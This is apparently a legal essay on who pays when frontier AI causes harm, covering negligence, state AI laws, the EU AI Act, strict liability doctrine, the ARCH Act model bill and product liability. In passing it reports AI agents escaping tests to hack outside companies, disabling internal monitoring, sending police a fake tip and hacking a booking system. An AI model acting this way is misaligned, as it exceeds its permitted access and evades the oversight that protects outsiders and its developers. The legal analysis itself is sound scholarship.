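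- In the test escape, a company that has lost $5 million could say that an unsupervised cyberattack is exactly the kind of event the legislature had in mind. The developer would answer that the statute concerns only much larger events.
- The attack on the hospital may not qualify at any size, because people directed the stolen model.
- The mass outage is large enough, but a research agent that corrupts software by mistake may have neither attacked anyone nor evaded control.
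- The modified model raises the same difficulty as the stolen one, since a human criminal is using it. The New York governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), also recognised that a developer may know little about what happened to a model that an unaffiliated party changed.

Developers will also point out that New York and Illinois expressly declined to create a private right of action, so nobody can sue merely because a developer broke the statute. A victim who relies on negligence per se already has a negligence claim and uses the statute only to prove breach, but some US courts refuse to allow this when a legislature has left enforcement to officials. The victim's best reply is that all three laws preserve existing rights and remedies, though a developer can answer that preserving existing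 claims does not make them easier to prove.

These laws are therefore likely to help victims more by producing evidence than by settling whether a developer breached its duty of care. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first state to require independent safety audits. The auditor must record material deviations from the Act's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted report and keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. A victim's lawyers could ask a court to order the developer to hand over the full version. An audit that finds no problems would help the developer, but less than it might seem, because the auditor mainly checks compliance and a company can comply with a weak framework.

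### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act exempts much laboratory work. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, so a laboratory test probably does not become real-world testing if a model accidentally escapes.

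By contrast, the Act's rules for general-purpose models presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, has high-impact capabilities that bring it under the rules on systemic risk. Its provider must test it, including by simulating attacks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from developing the model.

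These duties apply to companies that put a model on the European market, so a model that a developer never intends to release may not be covered. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says the obligations should not apply to purely internal use that is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. An internal research agent that caused a mass outage could well have met that description before the outage.

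The AI Act gives victims no claim for damages, so they would have to sue under national law. In France, breaking a statutory duty is normally a fault in itself. In Germany, a victim who lost only money would have to persuade a court that the relevant article was meant to protect people like them. English courts ask a similar question about Parliament's intention when someone sues for breach of a statute, but the UK has no equivalent of the AI Act.

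### Safe harbours

Two American bills would have gone beyond treating compliance as evidence. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced one of them, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, in June 2025, and it has not become law. It would protect a developer from civil liability for errors its product makes while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish the model's specification and a document describing its abilities and limits, and keep both up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. It also would not apply to any of the four test cases, because none of them involves a professional using the model to serve a client.

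The Illinois General Assembly's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), comes closer to addressing development hazards. As introduced in February, it would shield developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning either at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm through a weapon of mass destruction, or through conduct that involved no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a transparency report at release. It would lose the shield if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

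Under these thresholds, a developer could owe the full amount if a carelessly tested agent caused $900 million of damage, but might owe nothing if the agent caused $1.1 billion. It is also unclear how the shield would apply to an unreleased model, since the developer could not have published a report at release. The developer might still qualify under an exception that would lift the publication requirements if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference in abilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated.

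The law that Illinois enacted in July 2026 was SB 315, which has no such shield and expressly leaves existing remedies alone.

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes the reasoning behind this kind of immunity. A company that does not fear lawsuits can be open about its practices, and outsiders can then help prevent harm. This matters because a developer's own risk studies can otherwise become evidence against it. A safe harbour also offers certainty. A small developer that cannot predict what a jury would consider reasonable might prefer a demanding checklist to an open-ended duty. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a panel included safe harbours among six tools for reconciling innovation with public safety.

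The value of a safe harbour depends on what the developer must do to qualify. Under SB 3444, the developer must provide a "high-level summary" of its testing, thresholds and safeguards, and may redact parts of it. The developer chooses the thresholds and doesn't need anyone's approval for them. A company with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. On a literal reading, it would have to agree to those requirements but not prove that it had met them.

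Ohio's law on data breaches is a better model, because a business must show that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised standard. An AI equivalent would need a standard specific enough for a court to apply, such as a required method of isolating hacking tests, and an independent body to check compliance. No such standard is generally accepted yet. Until one is, a legislature could offer a more limited protection, such as immunity from punitive damages, to developers that pass an audit and disclose their incidents, while still allowing victims to recover their losses.

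### Federal policy and pre-emption

The Trump administration wants to rely more on lawsuits than on new rules, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing, the White House's Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

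Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in the Bloomberg report that existing law may leave no one liable for some of the harm that agents do. Some members of Congress want to fill that gap. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which is close to a negligence standard. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable even if they took reasonable care.

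The policy also depends on the states, because the United States has no general federal law of negligence. Yet the administration has been trying to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for proposals for a federal law to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress can override one by passing a statute, which lawyers call *pre-emption*. Whether victims could still sue would depend heavily on the statute's wording.

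In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued an engine manufacturer after a boat's propeller killed his wife. A federal statute barred states from enforcing their own "law or regulation" on boat equipment, but the Supreme Court held that this did not cover ordinary tort claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a catheter burst during a heart procedure. The statute on medical devices barred any state "requirement" that differed from the federal ones, and the Court held that this word included tort duties. The patient therefore could not sue over the design of a device that federal regulators had approved. The Court noted that regulators spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application for such approval. If Congress used the word "requirement" in an AI statute without creating a similar review, it could bar these lawsuits without providing any other check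 on safety.

A clause preserving tort claims would help but might not be enough. The statute in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) had one, yet the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag. It did so because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among safety devices. If a federal AI rule deliberately let developers choose how to contain their agents, a developer could argue that no jury may find it negligent for choosing one permitted method over another.

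A narrower federal law that displaced only state rules written specifically for AI would probably leave ordinary negligence law in place. It could still remove SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, along with the frameworks, audits and incident reports that victims might use as evidence. California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI could also be displaced, because it applies only to defendants who developed, modified or used AI.

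## Whether AI development is an abnormally dangerous activity

A developer that takes reasonable care and still loses control of an agent is not liable for negligence, however much harm the agent does. The main exception that US courts could apply without new legislation is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which older cases call ultrahazardous. Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, argued soon after the Hugging Face break-in that this doctrine already determines who should pay when models go wrong. Judges have applied the doctrine to explosives and nuclear waste but refused to extend it to many other dangerous businesses.

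### From Rylands v. Fletcher to the modern tests

In 1860, contractors building a reservoir for John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, found disused mine shafts and failed to seal them. When the reservoir filled, water broke through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's nearby coal mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, but the House of Lords held him liable in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). It approved a lower court's view that someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to cause harm if it escapes is liable for the damage if it does. Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, which English courts now take to mean extraordinary and unusual ones.

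American courts turned this into a rule about activities. Blasting is the standard example, and storing large quantities of explosives near other people is another. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling* (2009, reproduced in Open Casebook), a family sued over damage to their home after nearby blasting, and Maine's highest court held that they did not have to prove carelessness.

Under a related rule for animals, the keeper of a tiger is liable for its bites however strong the cage was, but the law has treated bulls, stallions and rams differently. According to a judgment in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, the owner of an ordinary animal is strictly liable only if the animal has "known dangerous propensities abnormal to its class". A developer that has watched one model repeatedly break out of tests is in a similar position to the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone. If every leading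 model does the same, the rule for tigers starts to seem a closer fit than the rule for dogs. No court has yet extended these rules to software.

The American Law Institute has published two versions of the test for abnormally dangerous activities, and different states follow different versions. Under section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* (reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School course materials), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Section 520 of the older *Restatement (Second)* instead lists six factors for a judge to weigh. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) applies these factors to AI, but its example is a tool that chooses which hospital patients get extra care, and a test of a hacking agent would raise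 different issues.

| Factor in section 520 | In section 20? | A test of a highly capable hacking agent |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk of some harm | Yes, as part of "highly significant risk" | Agents have repeatedly entered outsiders' systems, but mostly to take data |
| Likelihood that the harm will be great | Yes, as part of the same condition | Depends on what the agent can reach |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Yes | Disputed |
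| Activity not in common usage | Yes, as a strict requirement | Few companies run such tests |
| Activity inappropriate to its location | No | The building's location hardly matters, but its network connections do |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | No | Tests also show which models are unsafe to release |

Both versions cover only physical harm to people or property. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally excluded financial loss and data theft, though he thinks courts could extend it. The harm must also result from the danger that makes the activity abnormal. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their kittens. The farmer could not rely on strict liability, because blasting is considered abnormally dangerous due to flying debris and shock waves. *Strict liability is gaining traction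 as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an Anthropic research agent tried to fill in visa applications. Even if a court considered AI research abnormally dangerous because of cyberattacks, strict liability would probably not cover that incident.

English law is narrower still. In *Read v. Lyons* (1947), an explosion injured an inspector inside a munitions factory, and she lost because nothing had escaped from the premises. Later cases confine the *Rylands* rule to people with an interest in land and exclude claims for personal injury. An AI agent that leaves a data centre over a network and copies a stranger's files has escaped in the everyday sense, but it has not interfered with anyone's land. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) says that England is averse to strict liability and that its courts reach similar results by stretching the duty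 of care in negligence.

Civil-law countries tend to rely on statutes for particular hazards. Germany's Genetic Engineering Act, for example, makes a laboratory's operator strictly liable, up to €85 million, for harm that results from an organism's engineered properties. An AI laboratory is a close parallel, but German courts do not extend such statutes to new technologies by analogy, so the legislature would have to impose strict liability on AI laboratories itself.

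### Whether the risk remains despite reasonable care

In 1979 a railway tank car carrying acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, leaked in a freight yard in the Chicago suburbs. In *Memorandum and Order*, the trial judge, Moran, put the spill at 2,000 to 4,000 gallons and noted that about 3,000 people had to leave temporarily. The railway that ran the yard paid almost $1 million for the clean-up and sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. Moran held the manufacturer strictly liable.

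In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1990), the Seventh Circuit reversed the trial judge. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that the chemical leaked because someone had failed to maintain or inspect the tank car properly, not because of anything in the chemical's nature, such as a tendency to corrode tank cars. Negligence law could deal with that kind of failure. He also rejected the idea that trains carrying hazardous chemicals should avoid cities, since railway lines meet there and longer routes might cause more accidents. In his view, the label "abnormally dangerous" applies to activities, not substances. Otherwise, the maker of any hazardous chemical could be strictly liable for what happened to it in other people's hands.

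This precedent is a serious problem for Porcaro's best example, the Hugging Face break-in. He calls it a perfect case for strict liability because OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards. But if better safeguards would have contained the agents, the break-in resembles the leaking tank car, and negligence law is enough. *Reasonable Care Would Have Removed the Danger* (2016) reports that many courts treat whether reasonable care could have removed the danger as decisive, even though section 520 lists five other factors. In one of its cases, *Marmo v. IBP* (2005), people complained about a factory's emissions, and the court found no evidence that due care could not have reduced them to a safe level.

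A victim would therefore need evidence that even well-run tests sometimes fail, such as the number of companies that have had escapes. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models entered outsiders' systems during testing, and Google has revealed that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May 2026. Escapes at three leading laboratories may mean that nobody can reliably contain these agents, or that the whole industry is careless, as the tugboat owners without radios were. To tell which, a court would need to know how each agent got out and how burdensome it would have been to prevent the escape.

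A developer that argues that good containment is reliable helps the victim prove that the escape resulted from negligence, but if it argues instead that no containment is reliable, it concedes much of the case for strict liability. US procedure generally allows the victim to plead both negligence and strict liability in the same lawsuit, so the developer has to answer both claims.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, emphasises that no one knows how to make AI systems safe at arbitrarily high levels of capability. This argument is strong for a model with access to the outside world but weaker for a test, because a developer who cannot make the agent harmless may still be able to disconnect the network. The rule on wild animals is more favourable to Weil, because a tiger's keeper cannot avoid liability by showing that a better cage was available. Courts have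 long treated tigers as dangerous in themselves, whereas under *Indiana Harbor Belt* they would first ask whether a better cage could have prevented the harm.

Posner's example of an abnormally dangerous activity was a balloon flight. In *Guille v. Swan* (1822), a balloonist landed in a New York vegetable garden, and the crowd that rushed in to help him trampled the crops. He had to pay for all the damage, including what the crowd caused. Balloonists could not steer at the time, so he could not have known where he would land, however careful he was. Most US courts now apply negligence to damage that aircraft cause on the ground, partly because flying has become safe and common. A judge could similarly treat the most capable AI agents as abnormally dangerous while developers cannot control them, and return to negligence once they can.

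Missing evidence can also be a reason to impose strict liability. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), a petrol trailer came loose from a truck and spilled its load on a road, and a 17-year-old driver died in the fire. The Washington Supreme Court imposed strict liability, partly because such fires destroy the evidence of what went wrong. OpenAI has disclosed that agents inside the company were able to disable monitoring. If an agent did so before escaping, the victim could likewise argue for strict liability because the logs were missing.

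### Which activity, and how common it is

The answer also depends on how broadly a court defines the activity. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, considers treating "training and deployment" of advanced systems as abnormally dangerous. Porcaro would include both testing and using a model. These definitions cover much harmless work, including training runs that never connect to the internet. They also cover trivial incidents. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian user who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer.

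Blasting on a construction site is abnormally dangerous even though construction in general is not. Similarly, a court could treat as abnormally dangerous only those tests in which staff reduce a highly capable agent's safeguards to see how well it can attack computers. This definition identifies the danger more accurately than one covering all AI development, and it leaves most AI research under negligence. But a court should not define the activity as testing such agents on a badly isolated network, because bad isolation is a form of carelessness, and strict liability is supposed to apply whether or not the defendant was careless.

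Henson favours strict liability partly because AI is so unpredictable that its harms are almost impossible to foresee. But Section 20 requires a foreseeable risk, and *The AI Liability Puzzle* points out that foreseeability matters as much in strict liability as in negligence. An argument based on hacking tests avoids this problem, because developers run those tests expecting the agent to be good at breaking in.

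Testing the most capable agents is hardly common today, because only a handful of companies can afford to train the models it requires. But an activity can be in common usage even if few companies carry it on. The *Restatement (Third)* gives the example of a company that may be the only one supplying a town's electricity, but whose wires are everywhere and benefit almost everyone. A developer could make the same argument about AI models, but it is stronger for a model that the public uses than for a dangerous internal test, which most people neither see nor directly benefit from.

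Ramakrishnan expects the argument that these activities are uncommon to weaken as more developers, including some outside the United States, build models with dangerous abilities. He cites Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026 that open Chinese models would match Anthropic's most capable hacking model within a year and a half. The law would then become more lenient as the danger spread, which would be an odd result. Henson would drop the common-usage and location factors for AI. A court in a state that follows section 20 could not easily do that, but a legislature could.

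### How much risky activity to undertake

Supporters of strict liability make three main arguments. First, victims do not have to prove what went wrong inside a laboratory, and Weil adds that strict liability is easier for courts because they do not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Second, it puts the cost on the developer, which knows the most about the model and can do the most to make it safer. Third, it affects how much risky activity the developer undertakes, as well as how carefully the developer acts.

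Economists distinguish between the *activity level*, which is how much someone does something, and the *care level*, which is how carefully they do it. For example, a lorry driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier exposes more pedestrians to danger, but a court will ask only whether he drove carefully. If he had to pay for every accident he caused, he would also have to consider whether the prettier route was worth the extra risk.

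Suppose a developer takes all reasonable care over its hacking tests, but each run still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 million of physical damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $20,000 per run. Later runs are worth less than the first ones because they are less informative.

| Test runs | Value to the developer of each run, after its own costs | Expected damage to outsiders from each run | Does it go ahead under negligence? | Does it go ahead under strict liability? |
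|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | $100,000 | $20,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 101–200 | $30,000 | $20,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 201–300 | $10,000 | $20,000 | Yes | No |

Under negligence, a careful developer does not pay for the damage its runs cause, so it does all 300. The last 100 are worth $1 million to the developer but cost outsiders an expected $2 million. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for that damage, so it stops after 200.

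In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (2026), which Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence law cannot cover the decision to undertake a dangerous activity. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already apply it to such decisions. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Even in *Bolton v. Stone*, which the cricket club won, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket at all on a ground where it creates a substantial risk.

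He is right about decisions to go ahead or stop, such as whether to release a model with a known tendency to attack outsiders. But negligence is much less suited to deciding how much of an acceptable activity is too much. In the example, a jury would have to find that the 200th run was reasonable and the 201st was not. Strict liability leaves this calculation to the developer, which has the relevant figures.

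Weil also argues that strict liability would encourage safety research. The duty of reasonable care mostly requires developers to use established precautions, so they have little reason to invent better ones. If they had to pay for every escape, a new method of containment would save them money. This is perhaps the most persuasive argument for strict liability for AI in particular, because many of the necessary precautions do not exist yet.

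Strict liability could, however, reduce what the public learns from lawsuits. A claimant who has to prove fault will look for internal memos, ignored warnings and rushed tests, and what they find can damage the company's reputation or prompt regulators to act. If fault is irrelevant, the claimant has less reason to look. Ramakrishnan takes this point seriously but does not think it decisive, since claimants who want punitive damages will look for evidence of fault anyway. His proposed malfunction doctrine would also help victims prove fault.

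### Benefits that developers cannot charge for

In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), sparks from a traction engine set fire to a haystack, and an English court made the owner pay although he had not been careless. The court reasoned that if the engine did not earn enough to cover the damage it caused, the public would be better off without it. Ramakrishnan's main objection is that this reasoning fails for AI because strict liability makes the developer bear all the costs while it receives only part of the benefits.

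The hacking tests also illustrate this objection. Suppose that each of the last 100 runs produces safety findings worth $15,000 to other companies, which the developer publishes for free. Each run is then worth $25,000 in total, more than the $20,000 of expected damage, but strict liability still makes the developer stop. Weil would still make the developer pay for the damage, but would subsidize it for producing the findings, through grants, tax credits or prizes. A subsidy of $15,000 per run would solve the problem here.

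Ramakrishnan thinks real subsidies could not be precise enough. A general subsidy for AI development would not change how a model responds to a request for code that someone might misuse, because the developer would still save money each time the model refused. The government would have to reward particular abilities in particular circumstances. He also notes that liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market despite their benefits to society.

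For hazards that arise before release, Weil has the stronger argument, since a government could fund safety evaluations more easily than it could price millions of chatbot answers. But if strict liability applied only to testing, a developer could avoid it by testing less and releasing a model whose dangers it did not understand. To prevent this, a legislature would have to require the tests or make release at least as costly for a developer that had skipped them.

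Ramakrishnan's objection is more persuasive about misuse. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer liable for the theft, a result Ramakrishnan thinks virtually every court would reject. A narrower rule could cover only abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan replies that no clear boundary separates attacking a power grid unaided, finding flaws in complicated software and finding flaws in simple software. These abilities pose different degrees of risk, which negligence is designed to weigh. That is true, but the law treats tigers and rams differently without a precise theory of dangerous animals, and a legislature could set a threshold based on standard tests.

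*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further than Ramakrishnan, arguing that any liability system for frontier AI would in practice become strict and that US law usually protects providers of basic technologies from liability for misuse. These arguments are a reason for caution about liability for misuse, but they do not justify protecting a developer whose own test damages a stranger's computers.

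Strict liability would probably harm open models most. Developers who give their models away have less revenue to pay for the harm, and they cannot monitor users or withdraw the model. Kahn lists the effect on open-source AI among the drawbacks of strict liability, and adds that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for a customer's mistakes may prefer to run the service itself. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) replies that giving something away does not excuse carelessness, and compares special treatment for open AI to the discredited rule that charities could not be sued. But his argument is about a duty of due care, so a person could accept it and still reject strict liability for open models.

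### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a model bill for US states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. The bill would declare the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model by a frontier developer to be abnormally dangerous. A court applying it would not have to decide whether care could remove the risk or whether the activity was common.

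The bill defines a frontier developer as one that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. A frontier model must be able to work in at least two areas of human thought and be capable of causing catastrophic harm. The definition of a developer also covers companies that control the developer's daily decisions about its models, but not passive investors. The bill exempts businesses that use or resell the model, cloud providers, ordinary users and accredited universities, unless the developer controls them. Those exempted could still be liable under other laws.

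**Which harms count.** Any one of four is enough:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage over 12 months.

Deaths and injuries can add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models, so 100 unrelated deaths could qualify. The infrastructure category has no minimum cost, so it is the easiest to meet.

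Under the bill, the developer could not argue in its defence that it took care, that it followed industry practice, or that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. It could still argue that its model did not cause the harm, or that its contribution was too remote. A developer that releases weights would be liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of release. The bill contains no express exception for theft, sabotage or war, whereas US law on oil spills excuses a polluter if an act of war was the sole cause.

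Under the bill, victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury. Contracts could not force them into arbitration or make a customer cover the developer's liability. The state's Attorney General could seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no such limit if the harm involved critical infrastructure. The bill sets no limit on damages, unlike the nuclear model that *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends for AI.

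*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, describes frontier development as ultrahazardous *only* when it causes catastrophic harm. But the clause that declares it ultrahazardous has no such limit, and another clause preserves claims under existing law. A company that suffered $5 million in physical damage could therefore argue that the legislature has declared the activity abnormally dangerous, and ask a court to apply the ordinary common-law rule. The bill also doesn't define "high-capability AI model", a term it uses in its clauses on open weights and exemptions.

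The institute says it is applying the same rule that governs other ultrahazardous activities. But a blasting company has to pay even for a single broken window, while under the ARCH Act a developer that caused slightly less than $1 billion of property damage might owe nothing without proof of fault. Illinois's SB 3444 would have done the reverse, protecting developers when damage exceeded a similar threshold. The ARCH Act's high threshold excludes everyday uses of AI, which avoids much of Ramakrishnan's objection about lost benefits. However, the act would also do little about the break-ins that developers have reported.

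### The four test cases

In the test escape, a court could accept that testing a highly capable hacking agent is uncommon and dangerous, but still reject the claim because copying files is not physical harm. The victim would have a stronger claim if the agent had damaged equipment or, in some states, corrupted data. The claim would be strongest if the agent had disabled medical devices and injured patients despite careful isolation. The ARCH Act would not help the company whose files were copied unless the intrusion also disrupted critical infrastructure.

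For the stolen model, the closest precedent in favour of the hospital patients' families is *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978). Thieves broke into an explosives store in Alaska and blew it up to hide their theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. The Alaska Supreme Court held the store's owner and operator strictly liable despite the thieves' crime. The families could argue that dangerous weights are like stored explosives. But the thieves set off the explosives where they were stored, whereas the model did its damage later and elsewhere. Ramakrishnan cites a North Carolina case that is closer on this point, *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013). The court held that possessing a dangerous but legal object does not make the owner automatically liable when someone else takes it and commits a crime.

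Weil acknowledges that developers may be unable to protect themselves against hackers working for a state. If so, the families can more easily show that the risk remains despite reasonable care, but strict liability might not improve security. It could still persuade a developer to train fewer dangerous models or keep fewer copies. The ARCH Act would apply if enough people died or the attack significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Its five-year limit for released weights would probably not protect a developer whose weights were stolen.

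Strict liability is least likely for the modified model. Courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who supply them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), for example, Oregon's highest court refused to apply it to a gun manufacturer because the danger came from misuse of the gun. A developer that posts a model's weights has carried on an activity of its own, but someone else commits the crime. The ARCH Act would make the developer strictly liable for catastrophic crimes it could reasonably foresee. Victims of smaller crimes would still need to prove negligence or find another claim.

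In the mass outage, the developer would argue that the activity is common because companies everywhere let software agents change code. The victims would answer that few agents can change software on which thousands of organisations depend. Even if the victims won that argument, the common-law doctrine would compensate injured patients but not shops that had lost only sales. The ARCH Act suits this case better because disrupting critical infrastructure is enough for liability. However, the Act does not specify whether a shop's lost sales count as "catastrophic harm" for which the developer must pay, and most of the claims by value could depend on the answer.

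## Product liability and its limit at release

Like a blasting company, a manufacturer can be liable for damage without proof of carelessness, but its liability comes from what it sells rather than what it does. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Company* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and California's Supreme Court let the jury infer negligence. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but would have held the company liable even if it had taken every care. He argued that a manufacturer can anticipate hazards that the public cannot, and can insure against accidents and spread the cost through its prices. The court adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963, and most other states followed.

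Courts generally let injured bystanders sue a product's manufacturer, even if they did not buy the product, as long as the manufacturer could have foreseen a danger to them. A company whose servers an AI agent attacked could be such a bystander, but only if the agent was a product and the developer had sold or distributed it.

### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

US law recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does, even if the maker took all possible care. Software rarely has this kind of defect because every copy is the same. A model that attacks a stranger's servers has departed from what its developer wanted, but its weights are exactly what training produced. A victim could argue that the intended design is the developer's published description of how the model should behave. Courts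 would probably hesitate to accept this, because it would make the developer strictly liable for almost any serious misbehaviour by a model it had sold.

A *design defect* affects every unit. Under the risk-utility test in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Suppose a company sells a coding agent without a filter that would stop it from attacking outside networks. The filter would cost $3 million, block legitimate work worth $4 million to customers, and prevent $8 million of expected harm. The agent is defective without the filter, because the filter's total cost of $7 million is less than the harm it would prevent. If the filter blocked $6 million of legitimate work, its total cost would be $9 million and the agent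 would not be defective.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. California allows either test, but its Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that jurors can use consumer expectations only if they know from everyday experience how safely the product should perform. Most people know that a parked car should not explode. They may also know that an AI office assistant should not break into a hospital's network, but they probably have no expectation of how reliably a model should refuse malicious requests.

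A product has a *warning defect* if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This type of defect is the least useful to outsiders, because the warning goes to the customer. A company attacked by an AI agent would have to show that a better warning would have led the customer to isolate the agent or not use it.

Design and warning claims are close to negligence because they depend on what was reasonable. Comparing the filter's costs and benefits is much like applying the Hand formula. Ramakrishnan suggests that even the rules on manufacturing defects and consumer expectations tend in practice to make a strong inference of carelessness conclusive.

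California's version of the risk-utility test still gives victims a large advantage. Under the standard jury instruction, a victim who proves that the design was a substantial factor in the harm wins unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a negligence case, the victim would bear the burden of proof.

Ramakrishnan worries that asking about a product's design will distract juries from how the developer behaved. A developer writes a model's system prompt (its standing instructions) but finds its weights through automated trial and error. If the developer's mistake was to test the model too little, asking about "an alternative design" is confusing. The law professor Catherine Sharkey, whom he quotes, replies that a design claim can include a developer's choices about training data and testing. Her argument works if better testing would have led the developer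 to build a different model, but not if the model would have been the same and the precautions around it were inadequate, as when a developer connects a test network to the internet or stores weights insecurely.

### Whether an AI model is a product

The *Restatement* defines a product as tangible personal property, but includes other things if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way to tangible property. Courts have generally refused to include ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, though it suggested that software might be one. An AI chatbot that gives bad advice about mushrooms is like the encyclopedia, while an AI agent that deletes a database is more like a faulty machine.

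US courts disagree about whether other software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri appeals court ruling that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. In 2023, a federal court in California treated some features of social media platforms as products, while a state court there held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims proceed.

The first major ruling on AI chatbots was *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play fictional characters. He died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversations with the chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service, and that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words as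 speech.

On 21 May 2025 the court let most of the case continue. It held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about what the chatbots said, but had also alleged that the app did not check users' ages or let them report problems, and that it gave its characters human mannerisms. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects.

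The court assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as courts must at this stage, so it did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. It also said it was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbots' output was speech, so the defendants could raise that argument again. The court let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component because she alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model and helped integrate it into the app. A developer that supplies a model for another company's app could face a similar claim.

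The ruling does not bind other courts. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one may give claimants false hope. The parties announced in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so an appeals court may never review the decision.

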